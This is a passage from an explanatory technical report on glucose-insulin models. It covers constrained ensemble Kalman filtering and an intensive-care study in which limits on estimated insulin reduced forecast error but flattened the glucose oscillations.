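\frac{dh_1}{dt} &= \frac{I_p - h_1}{t_d}, \qquad \frac{dh_2}{dt} = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{t_d}, \qquad \frac{dh_3}{dt} = \frac{h_2 - h_3}{t_d}
\end{aligned}$$

In the first equation, the pancreas adds insulin to the plasma, some of it passes into the interstitial fluid between cells, and the liver and kidneys clear the rest with a time constant $t_p$ of 6 minutes. The second equation describes the insulin in that fluid, which muscle and fat break down more slowly, with a time constant of 100 minutes. In the third, glucose comes from the liver and from food, $I_G(t)$, and leaves by two routes, one of which depends on interstitial insulin. In each of the last three equations, one quantity follows another with a lag, so $h_3$ is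 a delayed, smoothed copy of plasma insulin.

Four functions describe the processes that the equations refer to.

| Process | Formula |
|---|---|
| Insulin secretion | $f_1(G) = R_m / \left(1 + e^{\,a_1 - G/(V_g C_1)}\right)$ |
| Glucose use that does not need insulin | $f_2(G) = U_b\left(1 - e^{-G/(C_2 V_g)}\right)$ |
| Insulin-dependent uptake, per unit of glucose | $f_3(I_i) = (U_0 + U_m x) / \left(C_3 V_g (1 + x)\right)$, where $x = (\kappa I_i)^{\beta}$ |
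| Glucose production by the liver | $f_4(h_3) = R_g / \left(1 + e^{\,\alpha(h_3/(C_5 V_p) - 1)}\right)$ |

The model's 21 parameters include the rate at which food enters the blood, but not $\kappa$, which is calculated from $C_4$ and other parameters. At the standard values, insulin secretion rises steeply, from about 8 to 35 milliunits a minute, as glucose rises from 100 to 150 mg/dL. The liver's glucose production also responds steeply, falling from about 153 to 27 mg a minute as delayed insulin rises from 20 to 32 milliunits per liter.

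The delay allows this feedback to oscillate. Suppose glucose rises during constant feeding. The pancreas secretes more insulin, but the liver responds to $h_3$, which lags plasma insulin by 36 minutes on average (three stages of 12 minutes). Interstitial insulin also builds up slowly. Glucose keeps rising in the meantime, so the pancreas secretes still more. By the time the liver produces less glucose and uptake increases, there is too much insulin for the amount of glucose, and glucose falls below its average. Secretion then drops, but the earlier insulin keeps suppressing the liver's glucose production for a while, so glucose overshoots in the other direction too.

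A feedback loop keeps oscillating if its response is strong enough and its lags add up to half a cycle, because each correction then adds to the next swing. For a two-hour rhythm, the three stages add about 96 degrees of lag, just over a quarter of a cycle, and the rest of the loop adds more. If $t_d$ were 3 minutes instead of 12, the stages would add only about 27 degrees, and the swings would be more likely to die out.

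Albers, Levine and colleagues report in *A Simple Modeling Framework For Prediction In The Human Glucose-Insulin System* (2019) that numerical analysis of the ultradian model confirms this. As the parameters of the liver's delay vary, the model switches between a steady level and a rhythm. They add that researchers have proposed other causes of the rhythm, and that there is still no full explanation that has been carefully tested against data. If the model is right, though, $t_d$, which nobody can measure directly, determines whether the patient's glucose oscillates, and it is one of the parameters that the intensive-care filter adjusted.

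The full ultradian model also has an exact ambiguity of the *S* × *I* kind. If $R_m$, $C_4$, $C_5$ and every insulin state double together, the pancreas secretes twice as much insulin, but the liver and the tissues both need twice as much for the same effect, so the glucose curve does not change. A known dose of external insulin would resolve this ambiguity, as would fixing $C_4$ or $C_5$ at a standard value.

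A day of hourly readings is far too little data to determine two unmeasured insulin states and 21 parameters. Albers and colleagues conclude that the model is not identifiable from realistic hospital data, whatever its structural properties. Because glucose and insulin are coupled, the filter can correct a glucose error by making a large change to its insulin estimate, and for one patient it pushed that estimate well outside any sensible range.

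### Two models that agreed at the readings

The 2017 study of type 2 diabetes shows that much can remain undetermined even when forecasts look good. Albers and colleagues compared the ultradian model with the meal model, which describes digestion in more detail and has 12 states and 70 parameters. A Kalman filter personalized three parameters in each model. In the ultradian model, all three describe how insulin spreads through the body and leaves the blood, although nobody measured insulin.

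The five participants, all in their forties, recorded their meals and took their own glucose readings.

| Participant | Type 2 diabetes | Readings | Days | MSE, ultradian model | MSE, meal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 304 | 27 | 680 | 730 |
| 2 | Yes | 211 | 28 | 950 | 1,300 |
| 3 | Yes | 24 | 15 | 250 | 2,800 |
| 4 | No | 520 | 90 | 260 | 540 |
| 5 | No | 322 | 90 | 280 | 590 |

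The two models were about equally accurate only for participant 1, with RMSEs of 26 and 27 mg/dL. Between that person's readings, however, the ultradian model produced large, fast swings, while the meal model mostly produced slower changes. Averaged over all times, glucose was 116 mg/dL in the ultradian model and 101 in the meal model. That difference corresponds to roughly half a percentage point of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. The researchers wanted their forecasts to distinguish differences as small as half a point.

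HbA1c also provided an independent check. The ultradian model predicted participant 1's final HbA1c almost exactly, which supports the model's average glucose but provides no evidence about its glucose swings. The researchers would have needed a continuous glucose monitor to check the swings. They do not claim that either model is closer to the participants' physiology, and they note that changing some filter settings reverses which model has the lower MSE.

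The error score also depended on when participants took readings. Over 14 of participant 1's meals, the ultradian model had an MSE of 2,400 one hour after eating and 520 two hours after. The meal model had MSEs of 1,900 and 290 at those times. Participant 2 took no readings one hour after eating, so errors this large could have occurred then after every meal without affecting that person's score.

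### Estimating fewer parameters

One remedy is to estimate only a few parameters and fix the rest at standard values. *The Parameter Houlihan* (2019) presents a method for choosing which to estimate. In the intensive-care study, Albers and colleagues used it to find the parameters that most affect the mean and variance of glucose. They dropped plasma volume, which varied little among their patients, and added $t_d$ because it controls the rhythm. This gave eight parameters, from which they also chose a smaller set of five.

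The smaller parameter set usually made the forecasts worse. Without limits on the states, MSE after 24 readings was higher with five parameters than with eight for seven of the nine patients, and one patient's rose from 5,014 to 19,883. For the other two, it fell slightly, from 321 to 311 and from 444 to 413. The five-parameter version also tended to be too rigid to reproduce glucose oscillations, even though $t_d$ was still adjustable. *Offline and online data assimilation for real-time blood glucose forecasting* reports the same trade-off in type 2 diabetes, finding that estimating fewer parameters improved identifiability but made predictions worse.

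Fixing a parameter makes the answer unique but does not guarantee that it is correct. If a modeler fixes *S* at 0.5 in the earlier example and the patient's true value is 0.1, the modeler will infer that *I* is 20 when it is actually 100, and nothing in the data will reveal the error. In the larger model, errors in the fixed parameters distort the estimated ones, and insulin remains unmeasured.

### Removing insulin from the model's states

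The 2019 paper takes the other route, with a model that has glucose as its only state. In this minimal stochastic glucose (MSG) model,

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -\gamma(G - G_b) + m(t) - \beta I(t) + \sqrt{2\gamma\sigma^2}\,\frac{dW}{dt}.$$

The first term pulls glucose back toward a baseline $G_b$ at a rate $\gamma$, which combines the effects of the body's own insulin and other regulation. The second is glucose from food. In the third, $I(t)$ is the recorded rate at which staff give insulin into a vein, and $\beta$ is its effect on glucose. The last term adds random fluctuations with long-run standard deviation $\sigma$. The parameters to estimate for intensive care are $G_b$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$. The model estimates the effect of insulin on glucose without first estimating how much insulin is in the blood.

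If feeding is constant and already included in the baseline, and the patient gets no insulin, a forecast *h* minutes ahead has

$$\text{mean} = G_b + e^{-\gamma h}(G - G_b), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - e^{-2\gamma h}}.$$

The patient in the earlier example has glucose that swings between 110 and 170 mg/dL every two hours. Setting $G_b$ = 140 and $\sigma$ = 21 gives the model the right average and the right amount of variation, but it cannot predict when the lows will come. If $\gamma$ is 0.02 per minute, the one-hour forecast from a peak of 170 is 149 with a standard deviation of 20, while the patient's glucose will be at its low of 110.

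Albers and colleagues accept this loss because sparse readings rarely determine the timing. They tested the model on three people with type 2 diabetes and three intensive-care patients, and found it generally more accurate than more elaborate models built for each setting. The result is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how often the simpler model will do better.

The MSG model also cannot explain how a patient regulates glucose. A low $\gamma$ could mean that the pancreas secretes little insulin or that the tissues respond weakly to it, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Intravenous insulin also affects the rate of glucose change immediately, without the delays in the ultradian model. Having only four parameters does not guarantee sensible values. Albers and colleagues had to restrict the combinations of $G_b$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to keep simulated glucose realistic.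 Even with these restrictions, a $\beta$ that changes sharply whenever new data arrive is a poor basis for dosing.

The simplification may be worthwhile for setting an insulin rate. *A Stochastic Model-Based Control Methodology for Glycemic Management* (Sirlanci, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2024) used the MSG model to choose intravenous insulin rates for intensive-care patients. In simulated patients, the method kept glucose in the target range more consistently than two existing hospital protocols. A clinician who wants estimates of insulin secretion, or a forecast that includes the rhythm, still needs a model that includes insulin as a state, and has to keep that model's states plausible by other means, such as upper and lower bounds.

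## How hard limits are built into a state estimator

A modeler who keeps insulin as a state can at least rule out values that no body produces. Plasma insulin cannot be negative, and a clinician can usually give a plausible range for it. A hard constraint enforces such a limit exactly at the step where it applies, while a soft constraint only penalizes violations. Albers, Blancquart and colleagues (2019) developed a general way to add hard constraints to the ensemble Kalman filter (EnKF) in *Ensemble Kalman Methods With Constraints*, and the intensive-care study used their method.

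### One cycle of the filter

The EnKF holds *N* copies of the model. Each copy is a list of numbers, $v^{(n)}$, with a value for every state and for every parameter that the filter estimates. When a new glucose reading $y$ arrives, the computer first runs each copy forward to the time of the reading:

$$\hat v^{(n)} = \Psi(v^{(n)}) + \xi^{(n)}.$$

Here $\Psi$ solves the model's equations over the interval, with the recorded food and insulin as inputs and the parameters held constant. The term $\xi^{(n)}$ is random noise that allows for errors in the model.

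Next the computer calculates the mean and covariance of the predictions:

$$\hat m = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \hat v^{(n)}, \qquad \hat C = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N (\hat v^{(n)}-\hat m)(\hat v^{(n)}-\hat m)^T.$$

The diagonal entries of $\hat C$ are variances, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together across the copies. If copies with more insulin tend to have lower glucose, the covariance between insulin and glucose is negative. A glucose reading can change the insulin estimate only through this covariance.

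The filter then moves each copy to the point $v$ that minimizes

$$J_n(v) = \tfrac12\,(y-Hv)^T\Gamma^{-1}(y-Hv) + \tfrac12\,(v-\hat v^{(n)})^T\hat C^{-1}(v-\hat v^{(n)}).$$

The matrix $H$ picks out glucose, and $\Gamma$ is the variance of the measurement error. The first term is the misfit to the reading. The second is the distance from the copy's own prediction, scaled so that a move costs little in directions where the copies disagree. Setting the gradient to zero gives the Kalman gain and the update:

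$$K = \hat C H^T(H\hat C H^T+\Gamma)^{-1}, \qquad v^{(n)} = \hat v^{(n)} + K\,(y - H\hat v^{(n)}).$$

Some versions add a different random error to the reading for each copy, which keeps the copies from becoming too alike.

With few copies, $\hat C$ has no inverse, because *N* copies differ from their mean in at most *N* − 1 independent directions. The filter then searches only along those directions. A parameter that has the same value in every copy therefore never changes, whatever the readings are.

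### A reading that pushes insulin too low

Take a copy whose prediction equals the ensemble mean, with glucose at 150 mg/dL and insulin at 60 in arbitrary units. The variances are 400 for glucose and 900 for insulin, and their covariance is −300. The meter reads 220, with a noise variance of 100. The gain is

$$K = \frac{1}{400+100}\begin{pmatrix}400\\-300\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

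The reading is 70 above the prediction, so glucose rises by 56 to 206 and insulin falls by 42 to 18.

The direction is reasonable, since copies with less insulin had higher glucose. But the update is linear, so each extra mg/dL in the reading lowers the insulin estimate by another 0.6, however low the estimate already is. A reading of 250 would bring the estimate to zero, and any higher reading would make it negative.

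Now suppose that insulin below 30 is implausible for this patient. The simplest repair is clipping, which resets insulin from 18 to 30 and leaves glucose at 206. The alternative is to minimize the same objective among the points that respect the limit. The lowest such point lies on the limit itself, so one can set insulin to 30 and minimize over glucose alone:

$$J(G,30) = \frac{(220-G)^2}{200} + \frac{(G-150)^2}{600} - \frac{G-150}{30} + \frac23.$$

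The derivative is zero at *G* = 205. The constrained minimum is therefore 205 and 30, compared with 206 and 30 from clipping.

The two answers differ because clipping raises insulin without adjusting glucose, even though glucose and insulin are still correlated after the reading. Their covariance is now −60, and the variance of insulin is 720, so raising insulin by 12 should lower glucose by 12 × 60/720, or 1 mg/dL.

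A difference of 1 mg/dL is trivial, and the objective is nearly the same at both points, 5.000 at the constrained minimum and 5.007 with clipping. The effect can be larger for a second hidden state. If the example also includes interstitial insulin, with a prediction of 70, a variance of 900, and covariances of −240 with glucose and 720 with plasma insulin, the ordinary update lowers interstitial insulin to 36.4. Clipping plasma insulin leaves it at 36.4, while the constrained minimum raises it to 46. In the ultradian model, interstitial insulin controls part of the uptake of glucose, so the two versions would forecast different glucose levels.

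### Minimizing within the limits

The constrained EnKF accepts any set of linear equalities and inequalities on the states and parameters:

$$Av = a, \qquad Bv \le b.$$

An upper bound is an inequality of this kind, and multiplying both sides of a lower bound by −1 turns it into one. For example, insulin ≥ 30 becomes −insulin ≤ −30. An equality can keep a total fixed.

The algorithm needs little new code. It runs the ordinary update, checks each copy against the limits, and minimizes $J_n$ again, subject to the limits, for only the copies that break one. A quadratic objective with linear limits is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Gupta and Hauser (2007), in *Kalman Filtering with Equality and Inequality State Constraints*, use an active-set method, which treats some of the limits as equalities, solves that easier problem, checks the answer against the remaining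 limits and revises the selection. More copies require more computation. In the intensive-care study, Albers and colleagues point out that a larger ensemble also represents extreme values better, which makes violations more likely. They found no substantial drop in error from increasing the ensemble from 50 copies to 500.

Each of these problems has exactly one solution, provided that at least one point within the filter's reach satisfies all the limits. A lowest point exists because the objective grows without bound as one moves away and the limits include their own boundaries. To see that there is only one, suppose two different points, $p$ and $q$, tied for lowest. Their midpoint also satisfies the limits, since the average of two numbers that are at least 30 is at least 30. For a quadratic function with second-derivative matrix $Q$,

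$$J\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) = \frac{J(p)+J(q)}{2} - \frac18\,(p-q)^TQ\,(p-q).$$

The last term is positive, so the value at the midpoint would be lower than at either point, which contradicts the assumption. Albers and colleagues note that the proof also covers curved limits, as long as the permitted region is closed and convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The proof requires measurements that depend linearly on the state, as glucose readings do.

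If every copy has the same value for some parameter and that value lies outside the parameter's limits, no permitted move can bring it back inside them, so the problem has no solution.

A model can also be unidentifiable even when each update has a unique solution. The same paper tests a related algorithm on simulated earthquake data to estimate how fast shear waves travel through layers of soil. One parameter settled close to its upper limit of 100. Changing that limit changed the parameter's estimate but had little effect on the estimated wave speeds. An insulin estimate that sits on its bound may likewise depend more on the choice of bound than on the patient.

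### Other ways to bound a filter

Methods that enforce a lower limit of 30 can still give different estimates of the patient's state. The estimates below start from the same prediction and the same reading of 220.

| Method | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update, no limit | 206 | 18 |
| Constrained minimum | 205 | 30 |
| Clipping | 206 | 30 |
| Shortening the whole update | 190 | 30 |
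| Truncating the distribution | 203.5 | 47.6 |
| Updating the logarithm of (insulin − 30), approximate | 206 | 37.4 |

Projection moves an estimate that breaks a limit to the nearest permitted point. It minimizes $(v-v^*)^TW(v-v^*)$ within the limits, where $v^*$ is the ordinary update and $W$ is a weight matrix that defines distance, so the result depends on $W$. If $W$ weights all directions equally and the limit is a simple bound, projection clips the estimate to that bound. Gupta and Hauser show that equal weights also give the same answer as restricting the Kalman gain so that the update cannot cross the limit. In the example, the restricted insulin gain is −0.43 instead of −0.6.

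A better choice is the inverse of $P$, the covariance that remains after the update. For equality constraints, Gupta and Hauser report that this choice gives the smallest error covariance. *Mathematically equivalent approaches for equality constrained Kalman Filtering* (2009) calls it the most natural one because it best describes the uncertainty in the state. It also reproduces the constrained minimum exactly, since

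$$J_n(v) = J_n(v^*) + \tfrac12\,(v-v^*)^TP^{-1}(v-v^*).$$

The constrained EnKF is therefore a projection in which the ensemble supplies the weights.

All of these methods put the estimate on the limit, although the patient's real value may be anywhere beyond it. *Attack-resilient Estimation for Linear Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Input and State Constraints* (2019) proves that projecting onto the boundary of an inequality reduces the estimation error and its covariance but introduces bias. Accepting that bias seems reasonable for a hidden state that would otherwise go negative.

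A cruder method is to shorten the whole update. *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations* (2026) does this to keep each EnKF step within a region where the filter's linear approximation should still hold. The paper contrasts this with a trust-region method, which would search the region for the best step. In the glucose example, the update has to shrink to 71% of its length to keep insulin at 30. Glucose then reaches only 190, and the objective rises to 6.5, because shortening the whole update also discards much of the meter's information about glucose.

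Truncation applies the limit to the whole probability distribution. After the ordinary update, insulin has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of about 27. Removing everything below 30 leaves a distribution with a mean of 47.6 and a standard deviation of 14. This calculation is correct if one accepts both the normal distribution and the limit. But if the filter treats the result as a new normal distribution and truncates again, the mean rises to 50.5 and the standard deviation falls to 12 without any new reading. *Applying Gaussian distributed constraints to Gaussian distributed variables* (2016) describes this drift toward overconfidence and reports that researchers disagree about whether to feed truncated estimates back into the filter.

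A log transform keeps estimates within a limit without any optimization. If the filter estimates the logarithm of insulin, every estimate corresponds to a positive amount. For a lower limit of 30, one can subtract 30 from insulin before taking the logarithm. *Quantum Tomographic Reconstruction with Error Bars* (2008), which applies a Kalman filter to quantum states, lists the general approach of choosing variables for which the constraints always hold. However, the filter now assumes that the copies are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, and a reading changes the distance from the limit by a percentage rather than an absolute amount. Limits that tie several states together are harder to express this way. Transforming glucose as well would make the measurement nonlinear, and the proof of a unique solution would no longer apply.

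Particle filters, which represent a distribution by weighted samples, can reject samples that break a limit. In the example, a third of the distribution lies above 30, so two out of three samples would be rejected. Amor, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2018) warn in *Constrained State Estimation* that such a filter may fail when most samples break the limits.

Their review also objects to constraining every copy in an EnKF, because they see no mathematical justification for it. They prefer methods that constrain only the mean, since a limit on every copy can be stricter than the problem requires. The 2019 paper answers part of this objection by treating each copy's update as a well-defined optimization, but this does not make the copies a correct sample of the patient's possible states. If the copies in the example had the normal distribution that the ordinary update implies, about two thirds of them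 would end up at exactly 30, and the average of all the copies would be about 36, well below the 47.6 from truncation. The spread of a constrained ensemble is therefore a doubtful measure of uncertainty.

Limiting every copy still has a practical purpose, because the computer has to run each one forward. The ultradian model raises interstitial insulin to a power whose standard value is not a whole number, so a negative amount would give no real result. In the earthquake test, the unconstrained method failed at its first iteration because the model could not handle the unphysical wave speeds it was given.

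### The 2019 glucose demonstration

For their glucose test, Albers and colleagues returned to participant 1 of the type 2 diabetes study. They ran 13 copies of the ultradian model and estimated its six states and one parameter, $R_g$, which scales the liver's glucose production. The limits were very loose. Insulin could range from 0.01 to 10,000, so its lower limit in effect only ruled out zero and negative amounts. The glucose limits correspond to about 20 and 400 mg/dL at the model's standard volume.

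Even so, the ordinary update often broke the limits. At the worst time step, 4 of the 13 copies were outside them. All the violations were at the lower limits and in unmeasured states. Glucose and $R_g$ never broke a limit. The average of the copies stayed within the limits throughout, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. Enforcing the limits shifted the estimates up slightly.

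The paper concludes that the constraints make every simulation in the ensemble biologically plausible, but this is true only in the sense that the values lie within the chosen ranges. The researchers had no insulin measurements, so they could not check whether the corrected values were closer to the participant's real ones. The demonstration also does not compare forecast errors with and without limits, and the researchers leave open whether constraints can cause pathologies in the algorithm's performance. The intensive-care study examines how tighter limits affect forecasts for real patients.

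### Between readings

At each update, every copy is guaranteed to satisfy every limit. The average of the copies also satisfies them, because the permitted region is convex. But the computer does not enforce the limits when it then runs the model forward to the next reading.

The ultradian equations keep insulin positive even when no limit is imposed, because clearance approaches zero as plasma insulin does, while secretion continues. They don't keep it above 30, however. If secretion stopped and no insulin returned from the tissues, clearance alone would lower plasma insulin from 30 to 11 in six minutes. In the intensive-care study, Albers and colleagues state that all updated copies obey the limits, yet they report that one patient's insulin was outside its range of 75 to 275 during the first day. Presumably this happened between readings.

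Gupta and Hauser offer three ways to keep predictions within the limits. The first, for equality constraints, alters the model's transition matrix so that a permitted estimate always leads to a permitted prediction. The second projects the prediction back inside the limits, as with the estimate. The third, which they prefer, accepts only estimates whose next prediction will also obey the limits. This method takes more computing time and is easiest to use with a linear model, where the additional limits are also linear. With a nonlinear model such as the ultradian one, the region of acceptable estimates may no longer be convex, and there may be more than one solution.

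These remedies apply the limits only at each time step, so a forecast can break them in between unless the modeler makes the steps short. They also restrict only the range of values, so a forecast can stay in range at every minute and still behave in a way no patient would.

### Why range limits admit the flat forecast

Convexity gives the constrained filter a unique solution, but it also means that the limits cannot rule out an average of trajectories that satisfy them. If the real trajectories all stay within a range, their average does too, so the conditional mean passes every range check that they pass. The same is true of any other convex limit on the trajectory, such as one on how fast glucose may rise or fall, so a convex limit that excludes the average must also exclude at least one real trajectory.

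Tightening the range makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, the patient's glucose swings between 110 and 170 mg/dL. Limits of 120 and 160 would exclude the full extent of these real swings but still allow the flat forecast of 140.

In one experiment, Gupta and Hauser simulated a car weaving along a road two meters wide, roughly in a sine wave, with position measurements so noisy that they hid the wave. Their filter's model included the sine wave, and the limits kept its estimates on the road. The limits alone could not have produced the weaving, because a car driving straight down the middle also satisfies them.

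Limits on parameters are different because a trajectory depends nonlinearly on its parameters. The strictest range for the liver delay $t_d$ in the intensive-care study was 6 to 24 minutes, which rules out the very short delays at which a rhythm tends to die out. But whether the model oscillates depends on several parameters together. The boundary between steady and oscillating behavior is generally a curved surface, while separate upper and lower bounds on each parameter can only describe a box. A box entirely on the oscillating side would guarantee a rhythm, but it could exclude parameter values that some patients have.

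### What a limit on oscillation would need

Albers and colleagues call for constraints that preserve how a trajectory behaves over time, but they don't specify any. Such a constraint has to apply to a stretch of time, since a single glucose value can't show whether glucose is oscillating. Moving horizon estimation would suit this kind of constraint because it fits all the states in a recent window at once. Amor and colleagues note that it accommodates constraints easily, although the computation can be heavy for nonlinear models.

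Suppose the period is known to be two hours, and write glucose over the window as

$$G(t) = 140 + s\sin\omega t + c\cos\omega t.$$

Glucose swings by $\sqrt{s^2+c^2}$ above and below 140. A swing of at least 30 requires $s^2+c^2\ge 900$, which permits every point on or outside a circle. This region is not convex, because the midpoint of two permitted points can fall inside the circle. For example, (30, 0) and (−30, 0) are both permitted and represent rhythms whose peaks are an hour apart, but their midpoint, (0, 0), is a flat line and is not permitted.

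The filter would therefore lose its guarantee of a unique solution. If the readings contain no information about timing and the ordinary fit is flat, every point on the circle is equally close to that fit, so the choice of peak time is arbitrary and the expected MSE rises from 450 to 900. The average of the copies is also no longer guaranteed to satisfy the limit, so the clinician would need to see the individual trajectories.

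Gupta and Hauser handle a curved limit in the usual way, by replacing it with a straight one that matches its value and slope at the current prediction. At the flat forecast, the slope of $s^2+c^2$ is zero, so the straight limit becomes 0 ≥ 900, which is impossible. The method therefore fails where the constraint is most needed. If the forecast already has a swing of 10, the straight limit requires a swing of 50. Repeating the step lowers this to 34 and then to about 30.2, so the method can work once some rhythm is present.

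*Continuous Limits for Constrained Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2019) extends the ensemble method to nonlinear equality constraints, including non-convex quadratic constraints in its numerical tests. Fixing the swing at exactly 30 would be a constraint of this type. A minimum swing is an inequality constraint, and the paper leaves those for future work.

One could instead constrain the parameters so that the model's steady level is unstable and small disturbances grow into a rhythm. The computer would have to find the steady level and test its stability for every candidate set of parameters. This would not fix the size or timing of the swings in advance, but the permitted region would again be curved and possibly not convex.

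Using any of these constraints would also require evidence that the patient's glucose has a rhythm to preserve. Glucose typically rises after a meal and then settles, so if staff switch a patient from tube feeding to meals, a constraint that still imposes a two-hour rhythm would make the model behave incorrectly.

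## The intensive-care glucose study in which lower error came with flattened rhythms

Albers and colleagues designed the constrained filter for patients with few glucose readings and no insulin measurements. In 2023 they tested it on nine such intensive-care patients. With limits on estimated insulin, the forecast error fell for five of them, in one case to about a fifth of its previous value. But glucose in the fitted models often oscillated only weakly or settled to a steady level, whereas real glucose normally oscillates under constant feeding.

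### Nine patients and eleven sets of limits

All nine patients had stayed in the neurological intensive care unit at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. The researchers took the records from the hospital's data warehouse and checked them by hand. Each patient had between 104 and 405 glucose readings over 13 to 78 days. Across all 240 patient-days, staff took about eight readings a day. None of the patients had an insulin measurement, but each had between 4 and 125 recorded insulin deliveries.

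The researchers replayed each record in order, as if the readings were arriving live, and checked every reading against a forecast made without it. For every patient, the filter started from the ultradian model's standard parameter values. This made the comparison fair, but it gave forecasts an initial advantage for patients whose physiology was close to standard.

The eight-parameter version of the model could adjust insulin secretion ($R_m$, $a_1$ and $C_1$), insulin clearance ($t_p$), glucose uptake ($C_3$ and $U_m$), and the liver's glucose production and its delay ($R_g$ and $t_d$). The five-parameter version kept $R_m$, $t_p$ and $U_m$ at their standard values. For each version, the researchers compared the unconstrained filter with eleven settings, which they built from these limits:

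| Quantity | Mild | Severe | Ultra-severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 20–1,000 | 40–400 | none |
| Plasma insulin (mU) | 10–400 | 75–275 | 100–250 |
| Interstitial insulin (mU) | 10–400 | 75–275 | 75–175 |
| Each estimated parameter | about a tenth to ten times its standard value | about half to twice its standard value | none |

Two settings limited only glucose, three only insulin, and two both. The other four added limits on the parameters.

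The study's table gives no unit for its insulin limits. The model's insulin states are amounts, and the appendix lists insulin secretion in milliunits (mU) per minute, which implies that the limits are in mU. In three liters of plasma, the severe range of 75 to 275 mU corresponds to 25 to 92 mU per liter.

According to the methods section, Albers and colleagues began calculating MSE 24 hours after admission, usually after 12 to 18 readings. In their tables, however, they describe the score as the MSE after 24 readings. The exact scoring window is therefore unclear, but the ratio of constrained to unconstrained MSE should still be a fair comparison if both filters used the same window.

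### Patient 593

Patient 593 had 262 glucose readings over 27 days and only four recorded insulin deliveries. With eight adjustable parameters and no limits, the filter estimated far too much insulin and, for about four and a half days, produced the near-zero glucose forecasts mentioned earlier. It adjusted the parameters at every reading and eventually reached values that matched the patient.

With both insulin states constrained to 75–275 mU, the forecasts began to track the patient's glucose after 1 to 1.5 days, or about 20 readings. MSE fell from 5,014 to about 1,050, which is 21% of its unconstrained value, and RMSE fell from 71 to 32 mg/dL.

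The mild range of 10–400 mU gave the same ratio, 0.21. For this patient, then, the benefit came from ruling out implausible insulin levels, and narrowing the range further did not lower the error. The ultra-severe range did worse, at 0.71. When the researchers combined severe limits on glucose and insulin with severe limits on the parameters, MSE rose to 3.8 times its unconstrained value, or about 19,000. The filter probably could not move far enough from the standard parameters to match this patient.

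The five-parameter version had a similar problem even without limits on the states, and severe insulin limits reduced its MSE by only 9%. Limiting insulin to a plausible range helped only when the model was flexible enough to fit the patient within that range.

### Results for all nine patients

In the following table, a ratio below 1 means that insulin limits reduced the MSE. The patients are in order of their unconstrained MSE with eight parameters.

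| Patient | Eight parameters: MSE without limits | Ratio, severe | Ratio, ultra-severe | Five parameters: MSE without limits | Ratio, severe | Ratio, ultra-severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 426 | 321 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 311 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 456 | 444 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 413 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 585 | 730 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2,795 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 296 | 1,254 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2,963 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 646 | 2,083 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4,702 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
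| 430 | 2,654 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 16,785 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 851 | 4,799 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 13,792 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 593 | 5,014 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 19,883 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 489 | 9,512 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 10,466 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Albers and colleagues count a ratio of 1.1 or more as harm. By that standard, with eight parameters, severe insulin limits harmed none of the nine patients' forecasts and ultra-severe limits harmed four. With five parameters, severe limits harmed three and ultra-severe limits harmed six.

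With eight parameters, the severe limits improved forecasts for the five patients whose unconstrained forecasts were worst and made no difference for the other four. The ultra-severe limits improved forecasts for the same five but worsened them for the other four. This pattern suggests that the limits mainly prevent gross failures, and that tight limits make forecasts worse when the filter already works.

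Large errors remained even where the limits helped. Patient 489's MSE fell by 60%, but the RMSE was still about 62 mg/dL. The researchers conclude that the forecasts are not yet robust for all patients. The tables give one ratio for each patient and setting, and do not show how much it would vary if the filter ran again with different random noise. This variation hardly matters for a ratio such as 0.21, but it could matter for 0.82 or 0.89.

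The paper's figures mostly support limits on the insulin states as the source of the improvement, although the paper credits limits on unmeasured states and parameters together. With eight parameters, limits on glucose alone changed MSE by about 10% at most, presumably because the readings already keep glucose in a sensible range. Adding mild parameter limits to mild insulin limits changed almost nothing. Severe parameter limits worsened forecasts for five patients when combined with severe limits on glucose and insulin, and for all nine when combined with ultra-severe insulin limits.

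### The flattened rhythm

The researchers then plotted the individual copies of the model for patient 593 under severe insulin limits. The copies did not reproduce the oscillation frequencies in the data, and many stayed close to a steady level. Albers and colleagues were most surprised that the constrained filter reached a lower squared error with less data but had "attenuated oscillations". They suspect a dynamics mismatch, meaning that the fitted model's behavior differs in kind from the patient's. In the paper's highlights, they describe such physiological errors as "a fundamental property of MSE minimization".

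This section's title is stronger than the evidence. The study reports an MSE for every patient, but it doesn't measure how large or fast the fitted oscillations were, or count the patients who lost them. The main evidence is the plots for patient 593, along with the researchers' remark that both filters often underestimated the variance of glucose. Patient 426 is a counterexample, because the model fitted without any limits oscillated and still had the second-lowest MSE in the table. Its average forecast was only weakly correlated with the readings, because its oscillations were out of step with the patient's.

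Readings taken eight times a day cannot directly show a two-hour rhythm, so we can only infer from other research that these patients' glucose oscillated. *A Unifying Organ Model of Pancreatic Insulin Secretion* describes a 1987 experiment in which Simon and colleagues fed people continuously by tube and took blood samples every ten minutes for 24 hours. Slow oscillations in insulin became more evident during the feeding. In *A mathematical model of brain glucose homeostasis*, a simulated constant glucose infusion produces a rhythm with a period of about 120 minutes and an amplitude of about 20 mg/dL, similar to that of the ultradian model.

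Critically ill patients may differ from the people in such experiments, particularly if they are receiving insulin. *Daily variation in blood glucose levels during continuous enteral nutrition* found a substantial rhythm in intensive-care patients, but it was a 24-hour pattern. Such a pattern has other causes and is much easier to track with a few readings a day. It is reasonable to expect a faster rhythm in the nine patients too, but nobody measured its size in any of them.

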